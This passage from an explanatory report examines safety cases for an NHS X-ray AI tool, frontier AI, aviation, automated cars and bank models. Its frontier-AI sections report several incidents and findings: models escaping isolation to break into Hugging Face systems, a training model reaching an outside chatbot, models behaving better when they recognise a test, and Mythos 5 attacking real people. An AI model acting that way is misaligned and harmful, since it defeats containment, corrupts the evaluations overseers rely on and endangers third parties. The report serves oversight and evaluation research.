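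| Each mark appears on the right patient's image | Code review, 3,000 images without a swap, and the patient's name beside the marks | Stands after a check of the new connection |
| The hospital would notice a drop in performance | Alarm thresholds and a named person who can suspend the tool | Stands in part, because the thresholds need a new baseline |

A claim that loses its support may still be true. The tool might even work better on sharper images. The new scanner is an undercutting defeater that removes the support for three sub-claims at once, because their evidence depended on the same assumption. The top claim therefore loses its support for X-rays from the new scanner but still holds for X-rays from the old ones.

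The company can repair the case with new tests, but if one in 100 GP patients has lung cancer, finding another 200 cancers would take about 20,000 X-rays from the new scanner. Narrowing the context would be quicker. The software could reject images from the new scanner, leaving radiologists to read them unaided. Meanwhile, the company could collect the evidence by running the tool on those images without showing radiologists the results.

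The table also makes a missing claim easier to notice. None of the five sub-claims covers what happens when the software stops working one morning and radiologists who have come to rely on it must read 200 X-rays without it. The top claim follows from the sub-claims only if the list is complete, and test results cannot establish that.

### Safety cases in the NHS

In England, two NHS standards each require a clinical safety case for health software, along with a hazard log and continued monitoring after release. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make the software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy it.

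The hazard log lists each way the software could contribute to harm, with its causes, the measures that control it and the evidence that they work. One entry for the X-ray tool might be "radiologist overlooks a cancer because the tool did not mark it". The company would rate how severe and how likely the harm is, add controls such as an on-screen warning and training for radiologists, and rate the remaining risk. NHS guidance offers a matrix with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. However, a rating such as "low" can still mean many failures in hospitals that take many X-rays.

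The company and the hospital must each have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who oversees this work and approves the results. The clinical safety case report summarises the hazards, the controls and the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The company gives its report to the hospital, which writes its own report covering local conditions. In the example above, only the hospital knows that it has bought a new scanner, so its safety officer has to reopen the case and tell the company.

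Neither standard requires an outside body to approve the safety case. The hospital is therefore the main independent reader of the company's case, and a small hospital may not have anyone who can evaluate a test of a machine-learning model.

Both standards were in force in November 2025, when *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) described their gaps. The standards are designed for software that behaves predictably, such as an electronic patient record, and do not define what evidence a company should give about a model's reasoning or drift. Gigiu proposes filling the gap with explainability methods, such as maps that highlight which parts of an X-ray influenced the model's output. NHS England has been reviewing the standards, so a company should check which version applies before starting work.

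Such maps could help to find hazards. For example, if they always highlight a biopsy clip, the tool has learned the wrong thing. The maps are much weaker evidence that a risk is under control, since a map can highlight the right part of the lung in an image that the model misclassifies. Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated sepsis tool, so nobody yet knows whether the proposal would help safety officers make better decisions.

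Many hospitals do not have the documents that the standards require. Oskrochi and colleagues (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to NHS organisations in England, asking which digital tools they used and whether each had assurance under both standards. Most of the tools did not have full assurance. The study covered digital tools of all kinds, so it does not give a rate for AI. DCB0160 requires the hospital itself to hold the documents, so not having them is a failure to comply, though it does not show that a tool is dangerous.

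### Putting a number on confidence

A hospital board might ask how confident it should be in the top claim. Suppose the X-ray company is 95% sure of each of its five sub-claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. With 100 sub-claims, each 99% certain, the same calculation gives 37%, which would make almost any thorough case look too doubtful to accept.

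The doubts are rarely independent, as the new scanner demonstrated. If *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the chances that each sub-claim is false, then whatever the connections between them,

1 − (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ chance that all are true ≤ 1 − (largest *d*).

The answer is between 75% and 95% for the five sub-claims and between 0% and 99% for the hundred. The second range is too wide to be of any use to the board.

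Dependence causes larger errors when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose the company starts with even odds that its tool is accurate enough. The tool then passes a test that an accurate tool is nine times as likely to pass as an inaccurate one, which raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise them to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. But if both tests used labels from the same radiologists, who overlooked the same cancers, the second result may add almost no information, and multiplying the odds by nine again would make the company overconfident.

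Researchers have proposed many more elaborate ways of calculating confidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve of them in 2017 and found an example for each in which it gave an implausible answer. All such methods also share a more basic limit, because they can combine only the doubts somebody has written down. A case that leaves out the possibility of a software outage therefore scores higher than it would if it included it.

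Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 gives logic priority over numbers. Each step in the argument should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are. "The tool works at hospital A" does not imply "the tool works at hospital B", so the author has to add and support a sub-claim that the hospitals are alike in the ways that matter. For each piece of evidence, the author asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, a certificate that good and bad companies get equally often is no evidence that a company is good.

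Authors also record every defeater they considered and how they answered it, so that a reviewer does not have to start again. Some doubts will remain, and the author must argue that the risk from them is small enough, both individually and together. Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard, that no credible new information would overturn the decision. Deciding whether a case meets it still takes judgement, but a reviewer can dispute a listed doubt more easily than a figure of 77%.

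### The Nimrod inquiry and other criticisms

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

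The people preparing the case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without checking it properly. The case failed even though it had the usual parts of a good safety case, including a hazard log and an outside reviewer.

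Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that such failures are likely because of confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. Leveson would have engineers try to show how the system could become unsafe. The X-ray company also has a commercial reason for this bias, since it can't sell the tool without a favourable conclusion.

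The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is also thin. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the industry's equipment, training and regulator changed in the same years, so any of these could have caused a fall in accidents. Before-and-after studies of hospital software have the same weakness, but it is harder to fix for oil platforms because serious accidents are rare and governments are unlikely to assign safety cases at random.

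Large safety cases are also hard to review. Yu and colleagues cite one for air traffic control that could exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of a case this long may check its presentation but not its argument.

### Challenge from outside and the search for defeaters

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was badly done, and that abandoning the method would not have made anyone examine the hot pipe more closely. Haddon-Cave himself did not recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted them to be shorter and written by people who knew the aircraft, and he suggested renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

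Confirmation bias also affects the alternatives to safety cases. A company that submits a technical file or an application to the FDA is also arguing for its product, but a reader of 2,000 pages of test reports may have to work out the argument alone. In a safety case, the assumption about scanners is written down where a critic can find it. This defence of safety cases is convincing if someone competent reads the case, which did not happen with the Nimrod. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that who pays the reader also matters.

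A safety case can also include the search for faults. Eliminative argumentation, a method with its own notation that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed between about 2012 and 2015, builds confidence by listing reasons for doubt and eliminating them. For the sub-claim that the tool marks at least 85% of cancers, the list might include faulty labels, training images in the test set, unusually large tumours and a change of scanner. If the company has eliminated three of the four, a reader can see which one remains. The number eliminated means little by itself, because a company could list 20 trivial doubts and eliminate them all. It is better for people outside the team to write the list and to be rewarded for doubts that turn out to be real.

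Language models might help people find doubts about a safety case with little effort. Yu and colleagues had four models review safety cases from healthcare, vehicles and computing. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. They date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A company could use a model to suggest defeaters, since a person can dismiss a bad suggestion in a minute. Relying on a model to declare a case sound would be riskier, because nothing would prompt anyone to check for a defeater the model had missed.

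No trial evidence supports these measures either, but they would be easier to test than safety cases themselves. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of cases, randomly assign reviewers to different methods and count the faults each group finds.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun working towards safety cases, a harder task for them than for the X-ray company. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers specify what an aircraft control system should do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a large model's abilities after training. Developers often have to argue that a model is no worse than what people used before, which may never have had a safety assessment.

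Clymer and colleagues (2024) group the arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would prevent one, that the model can be trusted to behave well even though it could cause one, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. As models become more capable, the argument from inability stops working and developers have to rely on the others.

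In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, it described its safeguards at each stage from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

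OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. One capable model can look for weaknesses in every layer, so the layers may fail together, as separately written versions of a program do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

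A smaller incident tested several claims separately. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, which disproved the claim that it could not reach the internet. Monitoring did detect the activity, as claimed, with the system raising an alert within 15 minutes and a person starting to check three minutes later. Stopping the job then took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

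OpenAI mostly carries out its safety reviews itself, under the oversight of a board committee, but it has begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is closer to independent challenge than an internal review is, although OpenAI still decides whom to admit.

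### Models that recognise a test

Much of the evidence in safety cases comes from tests of how a model behaves, and a test is weak evidence about real use if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its findings on monitoring in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the findings, warns that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

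Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely from a safe model, and it raises confidence that the model is safe from 50% to about 90%. If the unsafe model instead recognises nine tests in ten and behaves in those as a safe model would, it passes about 87% of the time, and a pass raises confidence only from 50% to 52%. More tests that the model can recognise in the same way would add little.

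A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for addressing mainly whether its models consider this possibility, rather than whether doing so changes their behaviour. The company reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model connected awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much, which readers need to know to decide how far to discount the results.

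*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such an effect. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Testing the new model only with that sentence in place would therefore have underestimated its rate of cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

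Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought the setting was artificial. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault rather than excuse it because the model believed it was in a simulation.

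A developer can make a model less likely to suspect a test by making tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI, for example, replays its staff's real coding sessions with a new model to see how it behaves. The safety case should also state the assumption that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and the developer should try to refute this assumption by running the same tasks with and without clues that they are tests.

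## Evidence in aviation, road vehicles and banking

Aircraft makers, carmakers and banks relied on complicated software and statistical models long before hospitals began buying AI. Each industry justifies its systems with different evidence, partly because the failures differ. Airliner crashes are rare and kill many people at once, car crashes happen every day, and a bad credit model loses money over months or years.

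| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company show? | The software does what its requirements state | The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | The model suits its use, and the bank knows its limits |
| Which evidence counts? | Records linking requirements, code and tests | Safety case, simulations, track and road tests | Review of the design; predictions compared with results |
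| Who checks? | Aviation authority, partly through the maker's own engineers | Approval authority in many countries; in the US, mainly the maker | The bank's validators, with government examiners above them |
| What happens after release? | Accident investigations and compulsory fixes | Crash reports, monitoring and recalls | Monitoring and recalibration |

### From requirement to code in aircraft software

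The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Many of these objectives concern records that link every requirement to its code and tests, and back again. For example, an aircraft may have to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers write a high-level requirement, such as "sound the warning below 1,000 feet if the landing gear is up", and break it down into detailed requirements for each piece of code. Programmers then write the code, and testers derive their tests from the requirements. If a line of code serves no requirement, the developer has to justify or remove it.

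The developer also measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The warning depends on two conditions, so three tests are enough:

- low altitude, gear up: warning
- high altitude, gear up: no warning
- low altitude, gear down: no warning

If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", both tests in which the correct result is silence would fail. A single test at low altitude with the gear up would run the same line of code and still pass.

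DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. Aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm such a rate for software. Certification therefore relies heavily on process evidence.

The chain shows that the code matches its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The software worked as Boeing had specified. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

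### Learning assurance

A model that finds runways in camera images breaks this chain. Engineers can still write the requirement "detect the runway from three kilometres away in daylight", but they can't divide it into a requirement for each of the model's numerical parameters. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. The program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one image may run nearly all of the code without showing which runways the model recognises.

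The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a replacement called learning assurance, which it first defined in a joint study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. The developer sets requirements for the data as well as the system. It then has to show that the training and test images cover the expected conditions, document the training, and test the finished model on separate images. It also checks that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as on the developer's.

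All this depends on describing the expected conditions well. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three descriptions as central. The concept of operations explains who uses the system and for what. The operational domain sets out the conditions in which the whole system works, and the operational design domain sets out those the AI component has to handle. For example, the angle of the sun might matter a lot to a model that processes camera images but little to the rest of the aircraft.

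Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. If the developer divides five conditions, such as distance, light, weather, camera angle and runway surface, into four ranges each, there are 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and ten conditions give more than a million. Engineers therefore have to argue that the model will behave sensibly between the combinations they tested. If nobody lists a condition, it will be missing from the data without anyone noticing.

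Under EASA's guidance, the evidence needed also depends on how independently the system acts. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work in a team with them, and level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. The guidance so far covers the first two levels. Keane and colleagues place their experimental AI air traffic controllers between levels 2 and 3, so the guidance does not cover part of what they are building.

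SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing the first industry standard for AI in aircraft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE (2026) described it in April as "on its way". Panellists at a EUROCAE symposium agreed that the standard suits data-driven systems while keeping aviation's level of safety. But they came from companies such as Airbus and Thales and from EASA, and no one can tell whether they are right until the standard has been used in some real certifications.

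### Four standards for automated cars

Car safety standards divide the problem by cause. The examples below all concern an automated car that hits a pedestrian.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A camera cable breaks |
| ISO 21448 | Dangers that arise although nothing has broken, including foreseeable misuse | The camera works, but low sun hides the pedestrian |
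| ISO/PAS 8800 | Extra work for AI components, including their data | The training images included few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | Nobody considered what the car should do after the collision |

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The developer of a driverless car can't count on a driver to reduce the risk. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, so it is the closest to the X-ray tool's main problem, because a missed tumour usually involves no broken part. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment but leaves the developer to choose and defend its own performance targets.

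### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the distance *n* without a death has to satisfy

*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

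A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as the human average would have a 78% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles, and would then need to keep driving. Proving that a car is only 20% safer than the human average would probably take more than 10 billion miles.

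The distance depends on the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 224 million. The distance also depends on the outcome being measured. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so 1.4 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower crash rate. Developers can therefore learn about crashes long before deaths, but to draw conclusions about deaths from crash data, they have to assume that a car that avoids ordinary crashes also avoids fatal ones.

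### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, now has a comparable distance. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
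| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the benchmark for injuries to account for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

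The choice of city matters more. Waymo's injury rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, mostly because the benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are similar in the two cities (0.67 and 0.56).

Waymo produces these figures itself, and its success depends on them. However, it has to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. The work has also been peer reviewed, according to Quartz (2026), and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used insurance claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general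 driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent cars with modern driver assistance, so Waymo's newer vehicles don't explain the gap.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides another check that needs no mileage figures, by comparing the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. Waymo's data show 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169. If those figures are right, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and the mix of crash types is consistent with this. Comparing shares can't show whether the total number of crashes fell.

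Quartz reports that analysts have criticised the data because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore provide little evidence about performance on country roads or in heavy snow. They also combine many software versions. Waymo added more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, roughly a third of the total, so older software drove most of the miles.

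The main gap in the evidence is still on deaths. At the 2022 national rate, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and its percentages imply about three such crashes instead of the expected 58. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it would remain large even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets they use. Fewer deaths are also likely there, although nobody has yet measured that reduction precisely.

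### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses and lorries. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN's system of approvals. Each of these countries has to write it into its own law, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

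GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires a safety case, a safety management system, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. UN News (2026) adds that the management system must be audited and that simulations must meet strict criteria for credibility. Without such criteria, a company could rely on a billion simulated miles in which pedestrians never behave unexpectedly.

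A draft from January 2026 would require an automated system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving. This standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. However, a careful driver would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo's injury rate.

The rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Developers could tune their cars to pass a fixed set of tests, and no set could include every situation on the road. But fixed tests would be easier to apply consistently, whereas authorities in two countries could read the same safety case and reach different decisions. As with the Nimrod, a lot depends on whether someone competent reads the safety case critically.

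### Model risk management in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose in a recession. From 2011, American banks followed a guidance letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, which keeps the main ideas.

Validation has three parts. In a review of conceptual soundness, validators check whether the model's assumptions, data and method suit its purpose. In outcomes analysis, they compare its predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring then shows whether the model still works when products, customers or markets change.

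Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. If defaults were independent, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 173 and 227. If 260 borrowers default, the bank should look for the cause. The model may be wrong, or defaults may not have been independent because a recession made many people default together. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Hospitals have the same problem when only the patients a tool flags get a CT scan.

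People who build a model may be reluctant to find its faults, so the guidance calls for "effective challenge". The challengers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. SR 11-7 said validators should generally be people who had neither built nor used the model. The new guidance puts less weight on this separation and says quality depends on how rigorous the review is. That gives small teams more freedom, but competent auditors in Gujarat produced false results when they had the wrong incentives.

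The new guidance is also less binding. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers conventional AI but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a conventional model that scores loan applications but not to a generative AI chatbot that advises borrowers. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving banks to work out the hardest cases themselves.

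One of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its bank examiners. OCC (2026) follows an executive order in using the term "super intelligence" for the same technologies as AI. The OCC suggests basing controls on what could go wrong and how independently the system acts, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

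### What medicine could borrow

Waymo's practice of dividing failures by use is the easiest to copy. Medical software could count every image it analyses, by version and hospital, at almost no cost, so that regulators could calculate incident rates. Hospitals would still need to allow for differences between patients. Waymo's results in Phoenix and San Francisco show how much the comparison group can matter even when the software performs similarly.

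Aviation and driving also have a more precise way of stating where a system may be used. "Adults referred by GPs" leaves out the scanner, the patient's position and the image quality. The X-ray company could list these conditions, show how many test images it has for each, and have the software reject images outside them. Unlike a taxi company, which can avoid a difficult street, a hospital can't turn away a patient with unusual anatomy, such as scoliosis, so it needs an equally good service for patients whose images the software rejects. Stopping a system is not always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot carrying a load may cause harm by stopping. A hospital that has cut its radiologists' hours could have a similar problem when it switches its software off.

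Medicine differs most in the speed of feedback. A crash is obvious within seconds, and investigators can recover recordings from the aircraft or car, whereas a missed cancer may take a year to appear. But medical AI makes errors far more often than airliners crash. If one in 100 GP patients X-rayed has lung cancer and the tool misses 10% of cancers, a hospital group that takes 100,000 of these X-rays a year would have about 100 misses to study. The group would need to follow its patients and link later diagnoses to earlier images, but it would not need 275 million cases. Medicine can also randomly assign patients or clinicians to use a tool, which avoids much of the argument about benchmarks that surrounds Waymo.

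The most useful idea from banking is effective challenge, particularly for products that a hospital buys. Regulators expect banks to validate a supplier's model even if its code is secret, by examining its design as far as possible and checking its results. A hospital could similarly give someone outside the purchasing team the data to test a tool on local patients and the authority to stop its use. A bank with $30 billion in assets can afford far more validators than a small hospital can, so small hospitals would probably need to share them.

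However, banks have a stronger reason to listen to their validators. The US guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank that lends to people who don't repay loses its own money. When its model wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant bears most of the harm, and the bank may never notice. Medical AI is closer to the second case, because a patient whose cancer the X-ray tool misses may lose years of life, while the company may lose nothing unless somebody traces the error and sues. Medicine therefore has a greater need than banking for checks by people who don't answer to the company or the hospital.
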